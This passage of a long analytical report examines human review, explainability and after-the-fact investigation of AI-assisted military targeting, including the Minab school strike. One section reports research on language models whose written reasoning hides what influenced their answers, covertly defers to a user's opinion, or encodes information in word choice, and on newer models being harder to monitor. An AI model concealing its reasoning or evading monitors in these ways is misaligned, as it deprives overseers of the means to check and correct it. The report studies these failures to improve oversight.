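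Whether software improves the checking depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Suppose it gathers the evidence so well that a reviewer can check a target in 20 minutes instead of an hour. Fourteen people could then check 1,000 targets in a day as thoroughly as 42 did before. If the headquarters kept all 42, they could give each target three times as much scrutiny, but if it cut the staff to 14 or tripled the list, each target would get no more than before. Judging by Kohavi's figures, Israel used the Gospel largely to find more targets, and US forces used Maven to speed up their strikes on Iran.

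### Proposals to redesign the check

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July 2026. The bill would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. It would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI.

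The verification rule addresses a real weakness, but a source that is not AI can still be one that the AI relied on. The target database was such a source. It listed the warehouse as disused, and the program had used that entry. An analyst who checked the database would have complied with the rule and found nothing to contradict the nomination. A stricter rule would require evidence that had not contributed to the recommendation, preferably recent enough to show how the building was being used.

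The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill, approved in June 2026, takes a more general approach. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. These aims will conflict if recommendations increase faster than the number of people qualified to check them.

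At the Lantos hearing, Mysyshyn proposed testing systems under realistic time pressure and checking whether operators can interrupt them. This would extend validation from the model to its users. Records of approvals cannot show whether the human check works. To measure that, testers could give analysts a mix of sound and deliberately false nominations at the pace expected in war, then count how many of the false ones they stopped.

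Armed forces could also borrow from the design of the aircraft experiments by having analysts judge the pictures before they see the score. This would be too slow for every nomination, but a headquarters could require it for buildings in towns or for a random sample. Cases where the analyst's judgment differed from the score would then go to someone with time to investigate.

A low refusal rate would be another sign of poor checking. If a list is 90% accurate, as Lavender's reportedly was, a perfect check would reject about 100 of every 1,000 names. A unit that rejected only two would almost certainly be missing most of the errors. A unit that rejected 100 might still be rejecting the wrong names, so its commander would need to examine a sample of both refusals and approvals. But if the commander set a quota for refusals, analysts would have another reason to give the expected answer without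 looking at the evidence.

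## Can a complex model's output be explained to those who must answer for it?

An analyst who looks at the pictures of the warehouse will see the lorries but may still not know why the program ranked the building fourth among sixty. Explainability is the extent to which someone can give a true and useful account of why a model produced an output. What counts as useful depends on the job of the person receiving the account.

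The analyst needs to know of reasons to doubt the score, such as its dependence on a database entry nobody has checked for five years. The commander and the legal adviser need reasons for treating the building as a military objective. A high score is not such a reason, because the building's legal status depends on what people are doing in it. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* points out that under the law of war, the legality of an action often depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true. Human Rights Watch warns that states may start to substitute probabilities for legal assessment. An investigator needs to reconstruct what happened. A court or parliament needs a justification, including why the state used the program at all.

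An explanation detailed enough for an inquiry would be far too long for a commander who must decide quickly. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander with ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from a system that the commander did not build or review and "cannot fully audit".

### Six ways to explain one nomination

Suppose the warehouse program gives each site a score between 0 and 1 and nominates any site above 0.50. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the score depends only on whether lorries come at night and whether the target database lists the building as disused or as a working business.

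| Lorries at night | Database entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | Working business | 0.10 |
| Yes | Working business | 0.40 |
| No | Disused | 0.20 |
| Yes | Disused | 0.80 |

The warehouse scores 0.80. Feature attribution divides that score among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from a reference case, here a working business with no lorries at night, which scores 0.10. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. The lorries add 0.30 if they come first and 0.60 if they come second, so their share is 0.45. The disused entry adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The analyst would see "night lorries +0.45, disused entry +0.25", which together raise the score from 0.10 to 0.80.

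Suppose the analyst suspects that the entry is out of date and subtracts its share from the score. That leaves 0.55, so the warehouse still seems to qualify. But the table shows that with a corrected entry the warehouse would score 0.40, and the program would not nominate it. The analyst calculated correctly but reached the wrong conclusion, because the entry's share is an average, which hides the fact that the entry matters most in combination with the lorries.

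*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends to all methods whose shares add up in this way and that are also linear, meaning that the shares for the sum of two models equal the sum of the shares for each. When someone uses these methods to infer how a reasonably complex model behaves, they can fail to do better than random guessing. Running the model repeatedly with different inputs can work better. For images, attribution produces a heat map of the parts that affected the output. An analyst who saw a bright patch over the lorries could not tell from it whether the model had mistaken fish vans for military transport.

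A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. Here it might read "if the entry had listed a working business, the score would have been 0.40". This is more useful to the analyst, who now has a reason to ring the port authority. But most outputs have several counterfactuals. The program could also have reported that the warehouse would have scored 0.20 without the lorries, which gives the analyst nothing to check because the lorries are plainly there. The altered case also has to be realistic. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that one earlier method of generating counterfactuals produced medically inconsistent descriptions of cancer patients.

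An example-based explanation shows the analyst the most similar past cases, such as two sites with night lorries that troops later confirmed as drone workshops. The analyst can compare their roofs, doors and vehicles with those of the warehouse. But if the files contain no fish merchants, the nearest examples will be workshops even when the building is harmless. An army would have this problem if it had discarded its records of harmless sites, as Israel's reportedly did with the Gospel's data.

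Calibrated confidence is a score adjusted to match how often the model is right. Without calibration, a score of 0.80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right. Engineers can check by collecting past nominations that scored about 0.80 and counting how many were correct. If 80 out of 100 were correct at desert bases, the program can display "80% likely" for similar sites, but the same score might be right only 30 times out of 100 in a port full of fish merchants. Even a correct probability gives the commander no facts about the particular building nominated.

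Source citation means listing the evidence behind a nomination, with dates and links. An analyst might see, for example, last night's satellite picture and a database entry last checked five years ago. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says that Israeli commanders must consider the underlying sensor data, the times of images and intercepted communications when they evaluate a possible target. Citations let a person judge the building directly, though they don't show how the model weighed the evidence. Citations help only if the person opens the links and has time to read the sources.

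The last option is to replace the complex model with one that people can read. A simple version might give three points for night lorries and two for a disused entry, and nominate any site that scores five. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a non-military example, software that applies formal rules to help police process data lawfully, with an emphasis on explaining each decision. Assaad and Dorsey think models whose reasoning nobody can examine are ill-suited to military decisions, and they want explainability and auditability to be requirements from the design stage.

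A readable rule can still be a bad one. The points system would nominate the fish merchant just as the complex model did, though a lawyer could see the fault before anyone used the system. The points system would also depend on an opaque image model to detect the lorries. If the simple model is less accurate, using it may harm more civilians, so engineers should measure the loss of accuracy before choosing.

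### Does a language model's stated reasoning match what produced its answer?

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, but that may not resolve these difficulties. Asked about the warehouse, a model might write that night deliveries to a disused building suggest secret production. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, distinguish explaining why an answer is correct from explaining how the model arrived at it. The second kind of explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers have mostly tested the faithfulness of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

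A common way to test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. It did so in 39.7% of cases for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. When the hint was that the user favoured a particular answer, the rate across all the models was 53.9%. If a staff officer's request mentioned that the colonel already considered the warehouse a workshop, that remark might therefore influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

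The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead researchers.

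Which text people see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A commander who received only the answer would usually miss the acknowledgment, but an investigator with the full reasoning might find it.

A different test removes parts of a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, using school mathematics problems and tasks that asked whether a text was positive or negative. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary to the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depended more on their written steps.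 The test may make some sound reasoning look decorative, because a sentence can be unnecessary when another one repeats it.

Mayne and colleagues asked a more practical question: does an explanation help an observer predict what the model will do next? They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question in which at most two details differed, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

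gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the errors. By this measure, the gain over 7,000 pairs of questions ranged from 11% to about 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to what drives their answers.

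But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, stating that it avoids taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Explanations like these are informative on average, but a legal adviser cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation in a target folder is misleading.

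Training may make models more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model that changed its moral verdict to match a user's opinion without saying so. After training, the model wrote that it was deferring to the user.

The newest commercial models have made some of this monitoring harder. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic's internal tests, by contrast, suggest that unfaithful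 reasoning is becoming less common in its more powerful models.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful to how it reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer and then justify it, it may need to write the text but do the real computation elsewhere, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each needs its own test, and no leading developer publishes results for all three. An armed force that buys a model from one of these developers would have to run the missing tests itself, on the version it intends to use.

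### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI. The programme aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a review of earlier studies. Trusting a system appropriately means accepting its good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones, but experiments have found that explanations often make people accept more of both.

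Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or with links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
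| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Only sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers (the last column) matters more for targeting, because an analyst who wrongly agrees may help to kill someone.

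Providing sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who had opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had not, though those who opened sources may also have been more careful in general. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself, so a well-written explanation can make people more likely to accept an error.

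*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that combined two kinds of evidence, as the warehouse program does. In the study, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that assessed photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's conclusion from each kind of evidence.

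When the two assessments agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. A display reading "imagery and phone data both indicate a workshop" might reassure an analyst in the same way.

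In that experiment, written explanations raised people's overall accuracy by about three percentage points but did not measurably help them reject wrong advice. The gain came from following an AI that was right more often than they were. The best strategy for overall accuracy was to accept all of the AI's advice, which would have given a score of 75%. An armed force that judged explanations by overall accuracy could therefore reward the uncritical approval it wants to avoid.

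The effect of an explanation depends on its form and on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong, text explanations led people with no experience of AI to switch to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. With bar charts, the experienced group switched 59.0% of the time. Example-based explanations did better in at least one pair of experiments, conducted by Chen and colleagues and described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026). Showing similar cases was the only method that improved people's overall performance, while highlighting important features did not.

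Some research measures only whether people like or trust an explanation. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), for example, used a loan-approval game and found interactive counterfactuals promising for building trust. Trust alone is a poor goal for targeting software. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its recommendations.

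None of these participants was choosing targets, and trained analysts may do better. An armed force could find out by running the test on its analysts, using deliberately false target nominations with and without each kind of explanation.

### What a log can show

Traceability depends on records and does not require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. A log of the warehouse nomination could show the outdated entry and the unopened pictures. It could also show that version 4.2 of the model gave a score of 0.80 against a threshold of 0.50, and that the analyst approved the nomination after 40 seconds. Those facts would help an investigator even if no one understood the model at all.

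If the coalition also saved the model and its inputs, the investigator could rerun the model with the entry changed to "working business". The score would fall to 0.40, which would show that the outdated entry was necessary for the nomination. Good records can therefore give the investigator a better explanation than any the analyst saw at the time.

Such a reconstruction has limits. If the model kept learning after the strike, the current version might give a different score, so the investigator needs a saved copy of the old one. With a language model, whose answers vary, the investigator might learn only that it nominates the warehouse in 70 of 100 runs. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa told the Lantos Commission that it can be hard to reconstruct how more complex systems produced a recommendation. He urged policymakers to ask whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards.

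Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* suggests that digital logs may still give investigators a better record of the moments before an attack than they had in earlier wars. It also notes that the law of war does not specify what evidence an investigation must collect. An armed force that never decides who must keep the logs may therefore have none when investigators ask for them.

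A log can show that an analyst spent 40 seconds on a target, but the commander still has to justify treating that as enough time.

### Secrecy is a separate obstacle

Anyone can understand the points system for warehouses, with its three points for lorries and two for a disused entry. The coalition could still classify it, because an enemy who knew the rule would send lorries by day. It might also classify the evidence to hide its ability to intercept the port's radio traffic. In both cases, people inside the coalition could explain the nomination but would not be allowed to explain it to the bakers' families.

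Davies and Bearman explain that developers withhold their models' raw chains of thought partly because competitors could use them to train rival models, and partly because the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Anthropic has said that sharing details of a model's architecture creates a high risk of leaks. An armed force's access to this material may depend on its contract with the supplier.

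Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Technical research may make a model easier to understand, but it will not give anyone access to classified files. An investigator with a security clearance can read classified evidence, and a court can hear it in private, though the public will still not know what it contains. For trade secrets, Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access under agreed terms. Several developers have set a precedent by sharing their models' raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

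When an official says a model can't be explained because it is a "black box", someone may have decided to withhold the information. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the Lantos Commission that much of what the public knows about military AI has come from journalists and whistleblowers, not from governments.

### Is human judgement equally opaque?

Defenders of complex models can reply that a commander's reasoning can't be inspected either. A commander who says he approved the strike because of the lorries may have been influenced by tiredness or the colonel's opinion without knowing it. He may have made up the justification afterwards, one of the faults Davies and Bearman describe in language models. Young's figures cover only models, so they do not show that officers would admit such influences more often than models do.

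No court demands a complete account of a person's inner workings, so it is fair to object to anyone who demands one of a model. A court asks what a commander knew, what checks he made and whether he acted reasonably. It can compare his answers with documents and his colleagues' accounts, and punish him for lying. A program can generate answers to the same questions, but it has no duty to tell the truth and loses nothing if its answers are false.

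The model is easier to examine than the commander in one respect, because an investigator can run it a thousand times and change one input each time. No one can repeat the commander's decision that night with a corrected database entry. But a hidden fault in a widely used model can affect every port where the coalition operates, well beyond the cases that a single prejudiced officer would handle.

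The comparison also omits that decision support adds a model to a human decision without removing the human. The commander's mind is as opaque as before, and one of his reasons is now "the program nominated it", which he may be unable to explain any further. An anonymous tip would leave him in a similar position. It might be a good reason to look at the warehouse, but he would need other evidence to attack it. If the pictures and a call to the port authority justify the strike, he can defend it without explaining the model. A list of each feature's share in the model's output will not make up for a lack of such evidence.

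## How are AI-assisted strikes reviewed afterwards?

A commander has to justify the warehouse strike only if someone asks him to. Armed forces can review a strike in several ways. Some reviews establish what the bomb damaged or whether it harmed civilians, and a few can decide whether anyone was at fault. None exists mainly to find out whether software gave bad advice, so investigators examine that only if they think to, and what they can find out depends on the records.

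### What damage assessors look for

US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three phases. Analysts first assess the physical damage, usually from video and pictures taken soon after the strike. At the warehouse, they report a collapsed roof. They then judge whether the building can still serve the purpose that made it a target, which may take days of further intelligence gathering. Finally, they assess the wider target system, which here means judging whether losing the warehouse reduced the enemy's ability to launch drones at the airfields.

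In all three phases, analysts largely assume that planners identified the building correctly. A collapsed roof looks the same whether the building held drones or fish. The lorries stop coming in either case, which looks like the end of drone production. If drones keep hitting the airfields, analysts may conclude that the enemy has other workshops. A mistaken strike can therefore count as a success. If engineers then use the damage assessments to train the software, the fish warehouse becomes a confirmed example of a drone workshop.

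### Who investigates, and who can find fault

The table sets out the main kinds of review in the US system.

| Review | Who orders it | Independence from the command | What it can establish | Can it find fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | The commander's staff, as routine | None | Damage to the target and its function | No |
| Civilian-harm assessment | The combatant command | Little, as the command's own staff usually do it | Whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians | No |
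| Administrative inquiry | A commander, who appoints an officer | Partial, as the officer reports to that commander | What happened, and whether people followed orders and procedures | Yes, and it can recommend discipline |
| Criminal investigation | A military investigative agency, often after a referral | Agents work outside the unit's chain of command | Whether the evidence supports a charge | Only a court can convict |
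| Inspector general review | The inspector general, sometimes at the request of Congress | Outside the chain of command | Whether policies and programmes work | Yes, but it can only recommend action |
| Outside fact-finding | News organisations, charities, UN bodies | Full | What happened on the ground | Yes, but it cannot punish anyone |

An administrative inquiry can fault people whom prosecutors would not charge. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. A military inquiry led to disciplinary measures against 16 service members. None faced criminal charges, because investigators concluded that they had not known the building was a hospital. But the commander who orders such an inquiry may have an interest in the result. If that commander had pressed analysts to approve targets faster, the officer appointed to investigate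 might hesitate to examine the pace of approvals.

Military and outside investigators tend to have different parts of the evidence. A journalist in the port town could find the fish merchant's licence in an afternoon but would probably never learn that software had nominated his warehouse as a target. A military investigator could read the log but might never visit the port.

The law of war obliges states to suppress violations but leaves them to decide how to investigate. As Just Security explains in its article on investigating wartime conduct, investigators have to judge whether the harm came from malice, a technical fault or a systemic problem, and critics have often accused states of too readily calling it an accident. If an outdated entry in its data caused an AI program to make an error once, entries of the same age may have caused errors elsewhere, and investigators who examined only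 one strike would miss this systemic problem.

### The records an inquiry needs

An inquiry into an AI-assisted strike needs more than the target folder.

| Record | What investigators cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Input data as they stood at the time | Whether the entry already read "disused" when the program used it, or someone edited it later |
| Model version and threshold | Whether a rerun reproduces the original result, and which other units used the same version |
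| Output as the analyst saw it | Whether the screen showed the age of the entry or only the score |
| Confidence, and how engineers calibrated it | Whether the nomination was strong or marginal, and whether the figure meant anything at a port |
| Warnings | Whether the software flagged a problem and someone dismissed it |
| Changes | Who altered the threshold, the ranking or the nomination, and when |
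| Time spent | Whether the analyst had a realistic chance to check |
| Reasons for approval and other evidence consulted | Whether the approval rested on independent evidence or only on the score |

Some of these records are easy to misread. A folder may have been open for an hour but unread for most of it. Written reasons are of little use if the analyst picked them from a menu or only signed what the software drafted. The system should also log nominations that people refused.

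With complete logs, investigators could look beyond a single strike and list every nomination that depended on an entry more than five years old, then reopen those cases before anyone complained. This is one way AI could improve review, since such a search would be very hard with paper folders.

### The US civilian-harm system and its cuts

The United States built much of its present system after *The New York Times* reported on deadly strikes in Syria. According to Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, the reports suggested that Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, tolerated and underreported civilian casualties. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered a plan in January 2022. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published that August, had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September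 2025. It provided for a steering committee of senior officials, specialists in the commands, a shared database of reported harm, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a hub for analysis and training that federal law now requires the defence department to run.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) evaluated the plan in a report dated 13 May 2026. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (the report gives both figures), but it finished none by the deadline. Some of the problems predated any cuts. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and user testing showed that the database was not yet usable.

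In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed closing the center or greatly reducing it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. The committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database, and many specialists left or moved to other jobs. According to an April 2026 letter to Hegseth published by the U.S. Senate (2026), civilian-harm staff at the combatant commands had been cut by "more than 90 percent", and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

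The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the center still had full-time staff and that a plan to ensure compliance was unnecessary. The inspector general classed both of the report's recommendations as unresolved and has little power to do more. Officials had also refused to let the evaluators watch a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress.

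The report has critics on the other side too. The Intercept (2026) quotes the center's former chief of harm assessments, who called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. An analysis in Just Security notes that the Pentagon's previous inspector general was suddenly dismissed, and that his successor's past ties to the Trump administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. Bias in the department's favour is unlikely to have produced findings this unfavourable to it, but it could have softened them.

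The report does not examine AI, but several of its findings are relevant to AI-assisted strikes. The Joint Staff never set minimum standards for a civilian-harm assessment, such as a list of questions to answer, so an assessor does not have to ask whether software nominated the target. It also never defined how certain intelligence must be before a commander treats a target as positively identified. An inquiry into the warehouse strike would therefore have no common standard for deciding whether "80% likely" was enough.

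According to The Intercept, on the day the report came out the US commander overseeing the Iran war said his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The lost database would have put such reports in a standard form that staff could compare with strike records, though it would not have confirmed them by itself.

Restoring the staff would not be enough, because the records were poor before the cuts. In 2021 the inspector general found that Central Command followed its procedures before strikes but kept inconsistent paperwork on civilian casualties. The command could not show whether its subordinate units had complied with policy.

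### Israel's standing mechanism

Since 2014, Israel's military has had a permanent body, the Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, that collects the facts about "exceptional incidents". Its members come from outside the chain of command of the operation they examine. They pass the facts to the Military Advocate General, the military's senior lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. A complainant can appeal that decision to the Attorney General, a civilian. In the US system, by contrast, the first inquiry usually depends on a commander appointing someone.

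The mechanism can work fast. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza on 1 April 2024, the military published its findings within four days and dismissed two officers. Most of the dead were foreigners and the attack caused an international outcry, so the response is weak evidence of how the mechanism treats less prominent cases.

The Military Advocate General's independence is also open to question, because the same office advises the forces on targeting and may have to judge attacks that its own lawyers approved. A body that examines individual incidents is poorly suited to finding faults in routine practice. If analysts spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, as one intelligence officer claimed, the fault lay in thousands of ordinary approvals, few of which would have looked unusual.

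### Strikes that nobody reports

A civilian-harm assessment normally starts with a report of harm, which may come from the unit itself, a journalist or a relative. If the bakers' families have fled, or do not know which air force dropped the bomb, there may be no report. Without one, the command has no reason to reopen the file on a strike that the damage assessors have recorded as a success.

Self-defence strikes can also get less scrutiny beforehand because, according to Lawfare, they can bypass the targeting process that deliberate and dynamic strikes follow. Self-defence is meant for emergencies, such as troops under fire, but US forces fighting the Islamic State invoked it when the threat was much less clear. Lawfare proposes auditing strikes afterwards, so that units know someone may check whether they bypassed the process.

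Audits of AI-assisted strikes would be most useful if auditors chose the strikes at random, because the choice would not depend on a complaint. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500, almost all supported by the Maven Smart System. If auditors examined 2% of these, or 270, and planners had misidentified the target in 1% of all the strikes, the chance that the sample included at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 93%. If the auditors could recognise only half of the mistakes from the records, their chance of finding at least one would fall to about 74%.

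A random sample also allows an estimate for the whole campaign. If auditors found three mistakes among the 270 strikes, the estimated error rate would be 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 3.2%. That range is wide, equivalent to about 30 to 430 mistaken strikes across the campaign, but it is better than no estimate. Such an audit would answer the question Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment raised at the Lantos Commission's hearing, as Military Times reports, about how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

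Audits could not replace inquiries into reported harm, because each strike would have only a 2% chance of being selected. If each audit took two people one week, 270 audits would occupy about 12 people for a year. Central Command's former team of ten could almost have done this work in a year, but its one remaining member would need nearly 12 years.

Audits happen after a strike, so they do not delay it, but commanders might object that fear of an audit would make crews hesitate when soldiers on the ground need help. Auditors could limit this fear by treating honest mistakes as lessons and referring only serious misconduct for investigation. It is harder to get the independent evidence that auditors, like analysts, need. This could come from witnesses, local records or outside researchers. Auditors should also work outside the command whose strikes they check. They could sample more heavily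 from self-defence strikes, strikes on buildings in towns and strikes approved very quickly, as long as they corrected for this when estimating the overall rate.

Hudson argues that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. The Pentagon is not currently required to do any of these. A pause makes most sense if it covers only the suspect function, such as target nominations based on old entries, because halting all targeting software during a war could also remove tools that help protect civilians.

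### What Congress has asked and proposed

In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal judgements in the Iran war. They also asked at what point people reviewed the AI's output, and whether anyone had verified the school in Minab as a target, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). In July ten lawmakers sent 20 questions about civilian protection, including its current staffing and funding. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it would reply to the lawmakers directly (*Amid Mounting War Casualties*), so the public may never see the answers. In November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm (*Questions for Congress*, 2026).

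Lawmakers would learn more from review times and refusal rates than from an assurance that a person reviewed every target. The Pentagon must already send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties. At the Lantos hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA suggested requiring the Pentagon to state in that report whether AI was involved in each incident.

Existing law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI, as Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 could change this. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the House and Senate versions. Section 1524 of the House bill would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends or materially influences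 decisions on force, and to add rules on auditability and traceability. The directive would then cover the warehouse program. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said it would be a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Section 1647 of the Senate bill covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require realistic testing, training for staff to question the software's output, and a repository of failures. Section 1653 would require a clear and accountable human chain of command for any use of force. Section 1502 of the House bill has a separate programme for reporting AI incidents.

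Whether staff report a problem depends largely on what counts as a failure. The warehouse program worked as its engineers intended when it combined lorries seen at night with an outdated entry, so staff might see nothing to report. The Senate proposals that Just Security examined do not cover investigations of civilian harm to which AI contributed. Several would require the Pentagon to keep records, and one, from Senator Mark Kelly, specifically covers targeting decisions. But they give little guidance on which details to keep, so investigators could still have no record of what output the analyst saw or how long the analyst spent on it.

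The House passed its version of the defense bill on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version, partly over the war with Iran. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take office in January 2027, it will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

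## What failed in the Minab school strike, and who has answered for it?

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US government has neither formally accepted responsibility nor published the findings of its inquiry, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from current and former US officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. A UN fact-finding mission published its findings in September.

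The clearest official statement came from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, which ran the campaign. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that he conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump has been less definite. Early in the summer he said "I don't think it was us", but in another interview he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause.

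### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the morning from video, satellite pictures and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across Iran were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and left for the supermarket, while two younger relatives stayed behind because their own father was on his way. Ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions.

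Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. AP could not establish how many hit the school, but officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles did, according to Hindustan Times. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the neighbouring base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If the mission is right, the missiles hit the target planners had chosen, and the error was in choosing it.

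### Why the death tolls differ

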